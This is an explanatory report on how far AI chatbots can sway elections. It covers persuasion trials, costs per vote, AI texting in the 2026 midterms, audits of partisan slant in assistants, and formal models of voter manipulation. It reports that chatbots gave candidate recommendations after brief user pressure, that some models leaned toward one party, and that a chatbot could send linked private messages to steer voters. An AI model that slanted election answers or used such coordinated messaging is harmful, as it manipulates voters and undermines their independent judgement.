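All of these trials paid people to take part, and most required at least a short conversation. Outside a survey, most people could ignore a chatbot's political message. The canvassers in the British experiment moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points, while personal contact by American campaigns late in a general election has an average effect close to zero. Different canvassers, issues and countries account for some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from the paid audience and from asking about policy instead of votes. If the AI is about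 twice as persuasive as a canvasser, and a canvasser's effect in a real campaign is close to zero, the AI's may be too.

The trials also exposed each participant to only one side. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, each American talked with a chatbot for Harris or a chatbot for Trump. The before-and-after gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, so most of the gains would have canceled out if both campaigns had reached equal numbers of people. Participants also answered the final question before encountering the usual news, ads and arguments with friends, except in the follow-ups, where the effects had shrunk.

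The candidate trials measured how people said they would vote, not their actual votes. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in those trials knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made some of them more resistant and others more willing to give the answer they thought was expected. In the British experiments on experts, participants did not know whether they were talking to a person.

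Public attitudes to chatbots may also change. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about the politics of chatbots, and that earlier persuasion trials took place while the technology had little connection to party conflict. That connection may be growing, as Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order on the subject. If voters come to see chatbots as partisan, the effects measured in 2024 and 2025 may be larger than those in future elections.

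Repeated use could make the effects larger, but none of the trials tested people talking to the same chatbot about politics every week for months, as many could with an assistant they already use. Repeated exposure is probably why partisan television was more influential than ads. The effects of chatbot conversations could build up in the same way, or each conversation could add less than the last.

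The results can still give a rough idea of how many conversations a campaign would need. In the hypothetical electorate of 5 million, 25,000 voters would have to switch sides to reverse a one-point result. Suppose that the American trial's effects carried over fully to real votes, that every gain was a switch from the rival, and that two-thirds of the effect faded. The campaign would then need between 3.5 million and 6.8 million completed conversations, which is most of the electorate or more. If it held them so close to the election that nothing faded, it would need 1.2 million to 2.3 million. With the larger Canadian and Polish effects and the same fading, it would need 1 million to 2.4 million. If the margin were 500 votes, about 35,000 to 68,000 conversations would be enough, even with the faded American effect.

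## AI persuasion in real campaigns

Researchers paid participants in the trials to talk to the chatbots. A campaign has to get people to start a conversation before it can persuade them, and most people ignore such invitations. Assistants such as ChatGPT don't have this problem because millions of people already ask them questions, including about elections.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

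In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Laboratory trials mostly measure the second step, because everyone in them receives the message. Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on both steps together:

**cost per vote = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect on each person reached**

The researchers used unskippable YouTube ads as their example of conventional persuasion. Google gives a price of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, but campaign practitioners said the average in the 2024 election was about $50, or 5 cents per showing. The researchers assumed that ads have a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, which works out to $100 per vote.

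Because nobody publishes a price for political conversations with a chatbot, Chen and colleagues estimated it by running ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to one. They then ran similar ads that offered $1 for doing so. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They assumed that each conversation had the 5-point effect that remained about five weeks after their survey experiment.

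| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The journal version, published in 2026, has almost the same range, $48 to $75, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026). The Meta figures count a conversation if the person typed at least one statement to the chatbot. Only 73 of the 102 people who took the $1 offer typed a second statement. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per vote from $53 to about $73.

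A campaign could not buy many votes at these prices, even though the chatbot looks cheaper. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid offer, and less than 1% of them had one of those 73 conversations. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That estimate may be optimistic because a university ran the ads, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors.

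### What the price comparison assumes

Chen and colleagues assumed that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in real campaigns, the lowest of their experts' estimates, but they acknowledge that they did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. If chatbots kept less than about half of their survey effect, ads would be cheaper, even at 1%, than any of the three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. If both methods kept 14%, the experts' median for ads, a vote would cost about $7 through ads and between $340 and $530 through a chatbot.

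Using the same discount for both probably underestimates the chatbot's effect, since people who type replies are paying attention, unlike many people who are shown an ad. The chatbot estimate still needs some discount, because the researchers' transcripts suggested that Prolific participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. Both estimates also count a change of opinion about tuition as a vote.

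If better models raised the lasting effect by half, in line with the newer chatbots' lead over the tuition video, the cost per vote would fall by about a third. Cheaper models would make almost no difference, since running the chatbot accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68 and the rest went to getting people's attention.

### Why exposure matters more

The 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a similar argument about online content in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually changes more minds than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

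The best of 100 presidential ads in 2020 would probably have had only about twice the effect of the average ad, while a campaign with enough money can reach many times more people.

Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, a chatbot conversation is a hundred times as effective as one showing of an ad. But only about one in 113 people who saw the paid offer had a conversation of at least two statements, which almost exactly cancels the advantage. The lasting effect per person shown an ad is about 0.044 points for the chatbot offer and 0.05 points for the YouTube ad. Doubling the share of people who reply would help a campaign as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, and a reply rate near 1% leaves much more room for improvement.

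### Text conversations in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns used AI agents in 2026 to text voters and answer anyone who replied. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a campaign gives a vendor its website, speeches and press releases, and that the agent discusses only that material. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, said his firm uses a second bot to check each answer for errors.

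Santalucia told CBS News that Vector had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent, a slightly higher rate of roughly 1.7%.

Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, whereas the median conversation in the American trial by Lin and colleagues lasted about six minutes. Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing, which did worse in the British chatbot experiments than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Nobody has published a test of whether deep canvassing works better over an hour.

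Wilkins reports in *Based Voters* that about one in 25 participants in the American trial changed their vote after talking to a chatbot. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would change roughly 1,400 votes. A third of the effect lasted a month in the trial. If the same share lasted until the election, about 470 of those changes would remain.

Even that is probably too high. The separate rates were one in 21 for the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris and one in 35 for the one supporting Donald Trump. Both rates are about twice the gains across all participants (2.1 and 1.4 points), so they probably leave out people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. If the effect was 1.1 to 2.1 points across everyone who talked, the firm's 35,000 conversations would have produced between 130 and 250 lasting switches, and Parsi's 400 would have produced about five at most.

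These rates may not carry over to text messages. People who answer a campaign's text may already like the candidate, or may be angry enough to argue. An hour of conversation could also be more persuasive than six minutes. Still, the effect would have to be many times larger to matter in most races. If a campaign texted everyone in the hypothetical electorate of 5 million and got replies at Vector's rate, it would hold about 58,000 conversations. Even if one in 25 of those conversations switched a vote, fewer than 800 switches would last, compared with the 25,000 needed to reverse a one-point result.

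Even in Minnesota's 1st district, where 159 voters switching sides would have changed the winner, texting all roughly 326,000 voters would have switched only about 50 at the same rates.

The texts may also help campaigns learn about individual voters. Convos.ai, another vendor, rates each person from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. Public records do not contain this information. Campaigns can also receive full transcripts, and Parsi used his to find and call voters who strongly disagreed with him. But campaigns get this information only from the small share of voters who reply.

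### How voters judge AI outreach

Voters may also resent the contact. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a described campaign contact about an issue they considered important. They randomly varied whether the description mentioned a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

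In both countries, people judged AI outreach as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. Openly persuasive outreach was also judged more negatively, by a similar amount whether a human or an AI delivered it. AI outreach did not consistently make people less willing to take part, which was the outcome closest to a reply rate. The evidence that AI damages a campaign's reputation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it discourages people from replying.

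Participants judged a description rather than a conversation of their own, and they knew that the contact came from an AI. Most American states do not require campaigns to tell voters this. Disclosure may not make the arguments less persuasive, however. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

### Chatbots that voters consult themselves

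Many more people ask chatbots about elections without any campaign contacting them. Estimates of how many vary widely:

- Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of American adults were doing so, according to an October survey by the Pew Research Center. Most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues.
- Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May survey in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots.
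- NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a September survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, in which about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots for election news and voting.
- Researchers at Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, cite another survey that put use for election-related information at 40%.

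The surveys asked different questions of different groups, and people who plan to use a chatbot may not end up using one. Pew's figure is the safest estimate for the 2026 election because it covers all adults and comes from shortly before the vote. It still amounts to about 20 million people, roughly 600 times the number of conversations Vector had (35,000).

In a Yale University study, about 2,500 adults in the 35 states with Senate races used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to learn about the candidates in October 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic-language news report. Most asked for basic information, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. That share cannot be applied to voters in general, because the study included only people who already used chatbots at least once a week and assigned them the task of asking about the candidates.

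When people asked the chatbots to recommend a candidate without describing their political views, only Grok did so fairly regularly, in 14% of those conversations. After people shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

NPR got similar results with invented voters in New York (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). All five chatbots it tested refused at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some claiming that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave a list of candidates to match the voter's views.

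A chatbot that matches candidates to a voter's stated views may inform the voter without persuading them. For example, a voter who cares most about abortion rights might get an accurate list of candidates who support those rights. But the issues the chatbot asks about and the facts it mentions can each change which candidate looks like the best match.

### How far ChatGPT's answers lean

The Princeton researchers measured this in the own accounts of 160 ChatGPT users, whom they recruited in the last four days before the midterms from five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). A browser extension asked each question four times in each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and twice without it. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican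 side) without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election.

| Result | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that named a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Extra difference in slant when memory was on | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Shift toward the user's own party | 0.10 SD | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
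| Average rating on repeated news questions | −0.93 points | −0.92 points |

The shift toward the user's party before the election was less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, an answer was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. One user would find a slant that small almost impossible to notice. The results are preliminary, and the shift after the election was not statistically significant.

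ChatGPT almost never named a candidate in the Princeton audit before the election, but did so in 79% of the Yale conversations where users had shared their views. The Princeton researchers asked a fixed question that mentioned one priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants could explain their views over several messages. ChatGPT may therefore be more likely to recommend a candidate in a longer conversation than in answer to a single question.

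ChatGPT also named a candidate more often after the vote. When the researchers asked whom people should have voted for, it named one in 5.5% of answers, usually a Democrat, and the rate was the same with memory on and off. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from the election being over or from the question being in the past tense.

The shift toward each user's own party probably matters less for election results than a slant in the same direction for everyone. If Democrats get slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, the effects largely cancel in the vote count, though they may make both groups more certain. Answers to the repeated news questions were rated, on average, almost a full point toward the Democratic side, about ten times the personal shift. That average is less reliable because it depends on what two AI models rate as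 neutral and on which news events the researchers chose. The personal shift is measured by comparing answers to the same question in the same account.

AI assistants may lean toward different parties. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study by the research studio Convovo of nearly 500 congressional and governor's races. When the researchers demanded a single name through the developer interface, Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time and OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97% of the time. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question, so these forced choices are a poor guide to what most users see. They do suggest that Grok and OpenAI's model would favor opposite parties if they influenced voters at all.

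### An audience already in place

Campaigns have to pay for each conversation with a voter, but people start conversations with AI assistants on their own. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information. These users are attentive because they want the answer, and whoever controls the assistant's answers could reach them without an advertising budget.

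If an assistant argued for one presidential candidate to 8% of voters in the hypothetical electorate of 5 million, or 400,000 people, and had the same lasting effect as a single conversation in the American trial (0.4 to 0.7 points), the candidate would gain 1,600 to 2,800 votes. If four in ten voters asked it about the election, the gain would be 8,000 to 14,000. That is still too few to reverse a one-point result, but 10 to 18 times as many as texting everyone would win, even at the higher switching rate.

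The effect of a single conversation is probably the wrong measure of how much an AI assistant can persuade people who use it every week. Cunningham (2023) points out in *The Paradox of Small Effects* that any single ad is a tiny share of the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime, so small effects in experiments are compatible with a very large total effect. Repeated use of an assistant could also add up to a large effect, as repeated viewing of partisan television seems to.

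People also use assistants in the races where persuasion is easiest. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for lower offices that get little news coverage. Suppose 8% of the 20,000 voters in a local race, or 1,600 people, used an assistant. If it moved 5% of them, roughly the effect of one chatbot in the Canadian and Polish trials before any fading, it would switch 80 votes and change the margin by 160.

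Campaigns and influence operations also try to influence chatbots' answers by writing web pages for them to pick up and repeat. A campaign that succeeded would reach voters who had never opened its texts. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate "may reflect who worked hardest to get into it." A nonprofit that tested chatbots found that they tended to cite less trustworthy websites when asked about attacks on a candidate.

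### Effects on actual votes

No published study appears to measure whether AI persuasion changed actual votes. The persuasion trials relied on opinions and stated votes, and the Yale and Princeton researchers studied the chatbots' answers. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is about what people learned from chatbots around a British election. An American test of a deliberately neutral voting-advice chatbot also found gains in knowledge (Macdonald, 2026).

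A field experiment on texting would be hard to run, mainly because so few people reply. If people replied at Vector's rate, one in 25 of those who replied switched, and a third of the effect lasted, texting would change the votes of about 0.016% of the people texted. Detecting that by comparing people who were texted with people who were not would take more than 300 million participants. A better design would send everyone the same opening text and randomly give those who replied either a persuasive conversation or one about something else, as Working America's canvassers did at the door. That would still take about 44,000 conversations, more than Vector reported for the whole campaign, and everyone would have to answer a survey afterwards.

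An AI company with millions of users could test its assistant far more easily by randomly varying how it answers election questions, as Meta varied the political ads in users' feeds in 2020. But testing a deliberate slant on real voters would itself be an attempt to influence an election.

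## Formal models of swaying a group

Experiments measure how far a message moves individual people. Predicting the group's decision also requires a model of how their votes combine, and the prediction depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The same tiny nudge is enough to decide an election in some models and has no effect in others.

### One person and 10,001 voters

Suppose a persuader wants one undecided person to say yes to a proposal. If a message raises that person's chance of saying yes from 50% to 51%, the persuader's chance of getting the decision they want rises by one percentage point.

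Now suppose 10,001 people decide by majority vote. Each votes independently with a 50% chance of voting yes, and the same message raises each person's chance to 51%.

1. Before the message, the expected number of yes votes is exactly half the total, so the chance of a majority is 50%.
2. After the message, the expected number is about 5,100, or 100 more than half.
3. Independent votes largely cancel out, so the actual count usually lands close to the expected one. Its standard deviation is √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50 votes.
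4. The expected count is therefore two standard deviations above half, and the chance that the actual count is also above half is about 98%.

The message was worth 1 point with one person and is worth 48 with the group. For a chance p close to one half and n voters, the general formula is:

**chance of a yes majority ≈ Φ(2√n × (p − ½))**

Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. Because of the √n, the same nudge has a larger effect in a larger electorate. With 40,000 voters, moving each voter half a point would have produced the same gain.

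If each voter starts with a 46% chance of voting yes, the nudge raises that chance by a full point but barely changes the chance of a majority. The expected yes vote rises from about 4,600 to 4,700, which is still 300 votes short, or six standard deviations. The chance of a majority is then about one in a billion.

Both group results depend on voters being independent, but real voters are not, because they hear the same news and react to the same economy. To model such a common shock, suppose everyone's chance of voting yes shifts by the same random amount just before the vote. The polling errors discussed earlier suggest that this shift has a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.5 points of vote share. At 1.5 points, the shift and the ordinary scatter of 10,001 votes (0.5 points) combine to a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The one-point nudge is then about 0.6 standard deviations instead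 of two.

| Who decides | Gain if support starts at 50% (points) | Gain if support starts at 46% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1 |
| 10,001 independent voters | 48 | less than 0.001 |
| 10,001 voters, shared shock of 1.5 points | 24 | 2.3 |
| 10,001 voters, shared shock of 2.5 points | 15 | 6.1 |

Like forecast error, the shock makes the group less sensitive in an even race and more sensitive in a lopsided one. If all the voters followed a single coin toss, the gain would fall to one point, since the group would act as one person. The last two rows are much better guides to real elections than the second, but they still assume that the message reaches and moves everyone.

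### The square-root threshold

Computer scientists have reached a similar result by asking how large a bloc must be to control an election. They call this problem *coalitional manipulation* because it originally concerned voters who coordinate and misreport their preferences to help a candidate. In persuasion, the coalition is any group that will vote as the persuader wants.

In 2007 Procaccia and Rosenschein studied voting rules that award points according to each voter's ranking of the candidates. They showed that as the number of voters n grows, a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the result, while one much larger than √n can almost always elect any candidate it chooses. Xia and Conitzer extended this in 2008 to nearly all common voting rules. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012), Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz proved that for coalitions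 between these extremes, with c√n voters, the chance of success rises smoothly from zero to one as c grows.

In the simplest model, n people each choose between two options by tossing a coin, and one side's lead has a standard deviation of √n votes. A bloc of B people who vote together decides the result whenever the lead among everyone else is smaller than B. With 5 million other voters, √n is about 2,236, so a bloc of that size decides the election about 68% of the time, although it is less than 0.05% of the electorate. If half the bloc would have voted the persuader's way anyway, the persuader has to convert only about 1,100 people.

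Simulations agree with the theory. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) tested a rule that eliminates the weakest candidates in turn, and found that a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) reports the same smooth rise in a coalition's chance of success under the veto rule, in which each voter votes against one candidate. Mossel and colleagues credit both sets of simulations to Walsh and note that he also tried correlated votes and votes sampled from real elections. According to *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), Xia has more recently shown that under many standard rules a coalition's chance of success is roughly proportional to B/√n, where B is the coalition's size, until that chance approaches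 certainty. Xia's result assumes that every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

The theorem by Mossel and colleagues assumes that votes are independent, which they acknowledge is restrictive. The votes need not be perfectly even, but every candidate must keep a real chance of winning however large the electorate becomes. Otherwise, a coalition may need a fixed share of all voters to sway the result. In the example of 10,001 people who each have a 46% chance of voting yes, the expected gap is about 800 votes, or eight times √n. With a million such voters, it would be 80 times √n.

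Elections seldom meet these conditions, because their margins are usually too large. If 5 million voters tossed coins, the margin would exceed three times √n, about 6,700 votes or 0.13 percentage points, in only about one election in 370. A one-point win in that electorate, which most people would call close, is 22 times √n. Donald Trump's lead of 22,748 votes in Wisconsin in 2016 was about 13 times the square root of the state's turnout. The margins in Florida in 2000 and Minnesota's 1st district in 2026 were only about a fifth of √n and a little over half of it, so a small number of voters could have changed either result.

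The table compares how often a bloc would decide an election with 5 million other voters under the two assumptions. The last column uses a standard deviation of 3 points in the margin, or 150,000 votes.

| Size of the bloc | Decides the result if votes are independent | Decides the result with a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2,236 | 68% | 1.2% |
| 4,472 | 95% | 2.4% |
| 150,000 | practically always | 68% |

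A common shock moves more votes in a larger electorate, since a 3-point swing is 30 times as many votes among 30 million people as among one million. The bloc a persuader needs therefore grows in proportion to n instead of √n. A common shock also affects estimates of one voter's influence. According to *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), Fristrup and Keiding proved that under plurality voting, where the most votes win, the chance that one voter can manipulate the result falls at a rate of 1/√n. In the coin-toss electorate, one added vote raises a side's chance of winning by about 1 in 5,600. With the common shock, the increase is the 1 in 380,000 calculated earlier.

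How easily a coalition can manipulate an election also depends on how much voters agree. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) reports that plurality voting resists coalitions only when the concentration of preferences is above a critical level. The change at that level becomes abrupt as the electorate grows. An electorate with a clear favorite is therefore hard to manipulate, even in models where voters act independently.

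### Choosing what voters find out

The voters in these models respond to a nudge without thinking about it. Economists have also asked what a persuader could do to voters who reason perfectly. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 approach, the persuader chooses what investigation to run but cannot lie about the evidence it produces. Everyone knows how the investigation works and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

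Suppose a voter thinks a policy has a 20% chance of working and will approve it only if that chance reaches 50%. A perfect test would lead to approval 20% of the time. A politician who wants approval could instead order a pilot that always passes a good policy and passes a bad one a quarter of the time. The policy would then pass 40% of the time, and a pass would raise the voter's estimate to 50%, just enough for approval. No test can win approval more often, because the voter's estimate, averaged over the possible results, must stay at 20%.

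*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) applied this method to groups. In its main example, a proposal gives one of three voters a gain of 1.1 and each of the other two a loss of 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner, so each expects to lose 0.3 on average and would vote no. If the voters knew who the winner was, the other two would vote the proposal down.

The politician designs an investigation that always reveals the name of one loser and nothing else. The other two voters then each have an even chance of being the winner and expect to gain 0.05, so both vote yes. They form a majority, so the proposal always passes. All three voters were better off before the investigation, when they would have rejected the proposal.

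In the same example, the politician's chance of approval depends heavily on who decides. If the first voter alone decided, the politician could get approval at most 70% of the time, and that voter would do no worse on average than by always refusing. If a majority of the three decided, approval would be certain. If all three had to agree, the proposal could never pass, because their expected gains and losses always add up to −0.9, so at least one of them must expect to lose.

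Alonso and Câmara prove a more general version. Under simple majority rule, the politician's chosen evidence never makes a majority of voters better off, and it makes a majority strictly worse off whenever the politician must use different findings to win over different majorities. This can happen even when all the voters would agree if they knew the truth, since partial evidence can make them disagree. A unanimity rule protects voters because the evidence must convince all of them. If voters would agree when fully informed and also agree on which circumstances favor the proposal more, they all prefer a stricter voting rule, because it forces the politician to provide better evidence. Otherwise, some voters may find that a stricter rule blocks too many good proposals.

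The result depends on one person controlling all the evidence and knowing how each voter would react to it. A legislature that relies on a minister's pilot study comes fairly close to this, since the members' positions are usually public. A national electorate does not, because rival campaigns and the press supply their own evidence, and campaigns are poor at predicting individual responses. An obscure ballot measure falls somewhere in between.

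Real voters also differ from the model in ways that help the persuader. They rarely know how an investigation was designed, and the British chatbot experiments found that they don't reliably notice falsehoods. The rule that beliefs must average out to their starting point constrains a persuader only if the audience knows how the evidence was selected.

### Private messages in large elections

In Alonso and Câmara's model, voters have no information except what the politician shows them. If voters each have a little information of their own, a large election can combine it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed this in the modern form of the jury theorem, where voters have different preferences but the majority still almost always chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth.

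Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, studied whether a persuader can overturn the choice that voters' own information would produce. Public messages fail because that information still prevails in a large enough electorate, and private messages that are independent of one another also fail. But Heese and Lauermann show that private messages linked to one another can produce any outcome the persuader wants, including the wrong choice every time.

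For example, suppose a town votes on a dam that is either safe or dangerous, and most people want it only if it is safe. The persuader, who wants the town to choose wrongly, sends each voter a private report. Almost always, every report is true. In rare cases, nearly everyone gets a blank report and a few people get a false one. Voters know all this but not which case they are in.

In this model, a voter who would normally believe a report that the dam is safe considers what must be true for one vote to decide the result. If everyone had received the same clear report, they would all have voted alike and the result would be lopsided. A tie is much more likely when most people got blanks and had to rely on their own information. The voter therefore concludes that, in the only case where the vote matters, the report is probably reversed, and votes as if the dam were dangerous. Everyone who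 receives a clear report reasons the same way, so the town rejects a safe dam and approves a dangerous one by a wide margin.

With 10,001 voters, the reports in Heese and Lauermann's construction are true in all but about one case in 5,000. The persuader does not need to know the voters' preferences or what they already know. The method can also work with small electorates. In one of their numerical examples, 11 voters choose the persuader's preferred policy 93% of the time.

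This trick doesn't work on a single voter. Their vote always decides the outcome, so they don't need to reason about when it matters, and a report that is almost always truthful is good information. In a large group, each person acts on beliefs about the rare event that their vote is decisive, and Bayes' rule barely restricts what a persuader can make people believe about that event.

The most important assumption is that voters vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome. If most people instead took the reports at face value and voted accordingly, the persuader would have given them excellent information and the right policy would win. Heese and Lauermann tested a case where 40% of 199 voters ignore whether their vote is decisive, and the manipulation still succeeded with a probability close to 1. But the other 60% still reason in a way that few people probably do in a national election.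 There is some evidence that jurors in experiments and shareholders reason this way, which makes the model more relevant to committees.

The theorem also shows only that the bad outcome is one possible equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their vote. The same messages allow another equilibrium in which the majority chooses correctly. *Persuasion in Elections when Voting is Costly* (Heese and Lauermann, 2024) shows that the manipulation can work even when voting is costly and people can stay home, if few voters are committed to one side or voters' own information is poor enough.

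This model is a weak basis for predicting that anyone could reverse a real election. It is more useful for showing that the jury theorem's protection does not extend to linked private messages. Campaign ads are mostly public, and journalists can criticize them. A chatbot that talks to millions of people separately could tell each of them something different as part of one plan, and voters would notice the pattern only by comparing their conversations.

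### Paying only for decisive votes

A persuader can also change what voters gain from their choice. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that bribing a group can cost almost nothing, less than bribing one of its members. The main requirement is that the briber can reward a decisive vote differently from other votes.

Dal Bó's 2004 working version illustrates this with three neighbors who own a piece of land. A developer wants to buy it for very little and build on it, and the sale needs two yes votes. Suppose each neighbor would lose $10,000 from the sale. The developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows one neighbor's result for each choice.

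| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | $0 | 1 cent, because the $10,000 payment covers the loss |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$10,000 plus 1 cent |

Voting yes is a cent better in every row, so all three vote yes. With three yes votes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer owes three cents for a decision that costs the neighbors $30,000. If one neighbor had owned the land, the developer would have had to pay the full $10,000. Talking it over beforehand doesn't help the neighbors unless they can make binding agreements, because each still gains by voting yes. The scheme works for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to compensate everyone.

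Because each voter has so little control over the outcome, a vote can be bought for far less than the harm the decision does. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains that bribing more members than necessary makes each of them less likely to be decisive, so each will accept less. It uses the case of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who appears to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

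The near-zero price requires, among other conditions, that the briber can see how everyone voted and so knows whether a vote was decisive. If ballots are secret and the briber can pay only according to the result, Dal Bó finds that a majority of the voters must receive full compensation, which is $20,000 for the three neighbors and about $50 million for 10,001 voters with the same losses. Secret ballots do not end vote buying in practice, but they rule out this cheap version in most public elections. A briber who can see the overall vote share could in theory use more complicated offers, but would have to advertise them to the whole electorate.

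Voters must also believe that the briber would pay the $10,000 if it were owed. A company that deals with the same legislature for decades might have a reputation for paying, while an anonymous stranger making an illegal offer would not. Voters must also care only about the result. If each neighbor would pay $100 to avoid voting yes, because of conscience or criticism, the developer's cost would rise from three cents to about $300. Legislators who could lose their seats over a bad vote have a much stronger reason to refuse. Public voting therefore helps a briber check who kept the bargain, but it also lets constituents punish those who did.

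Groups can protect themselves by agreeing to penalize members who vote yes, which Dal Bó suggests is one purpose of political parties. They can also let any one member switch the committee to a unanimity rule before the main vote. The committee then no longer accepts proposals whose total harm exceeds the briber's gain.

Competition from a second briber also generally eliminates cheap capture, although it can survive if entering the contest costs something. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) study two parties that bid for votes in a general election and compare upfront payments with campaign promises. Dal Bó's assumptions fit a small board that votes publicly, with one rich outsider interested in the decision, much better than an election with millions of secret ballots and two well-funded parties.

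### When persuasion becomes cheap

All of these models treat voters' starting opinions as given. But small nudges have the largest effect when opinion is evenly split, so a persuader with enough reach might want to create such a split. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks how a governing elite would shape public opinion if AI made shifting it much cheaper.

In his model, the elite needs support from at least half the public for its policy, and its preferred policy may change from one period to the next. It can pay to move public support, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Opinion then stays where the elite left it. In the last period, the elite does nothing if the public already agrees or is too far from agreeing to win over. Otherwise it moves support to exactly 50%, since any further shift would be wasted.

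Before the final period, the elite also has to consider what it may want later. Suppose getting its way is worth 100 in each of two periods, shifting support by x points costs x²/4, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy in the second period. In the first period, it wants a policy that 80% of the public supports. If it wanted the opposite policy in the second, it would have to move support by 30 points at a cost of 225, which is more than the 100 it would gain. It therefore leaves opinion alone and accepts an even chance of failing in the second period.

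If the cost of persuasion falls by three-quarters, to x²/16, the elite's best choice is to push support for its own current policy down from 80% to 70%, at a cost of 6.25. It still gets its way today, and reversing course later would cost 25 instead of about 56. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position only ever moves opinion toward an even split. He calls this a "polarization pull", where polarization means distance from consensus. The model leaves the elite's aims open, so even a government that sincerely wanted the best policy in changing circumstances would have the same reason to keep the public divided.

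The prediction changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is easy for today's leader to steer but just as easy for the rival to win back. Each therefore has a reason to push opinion into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region, where support is lopsided enough that the rival would find it hard to reverse. This version is more realistic because most democracies have rival parties. In it, cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce polarization, depending on where opinion starts and whether the incentive to lock in support outweighs the incentive to keep the public evenly split.

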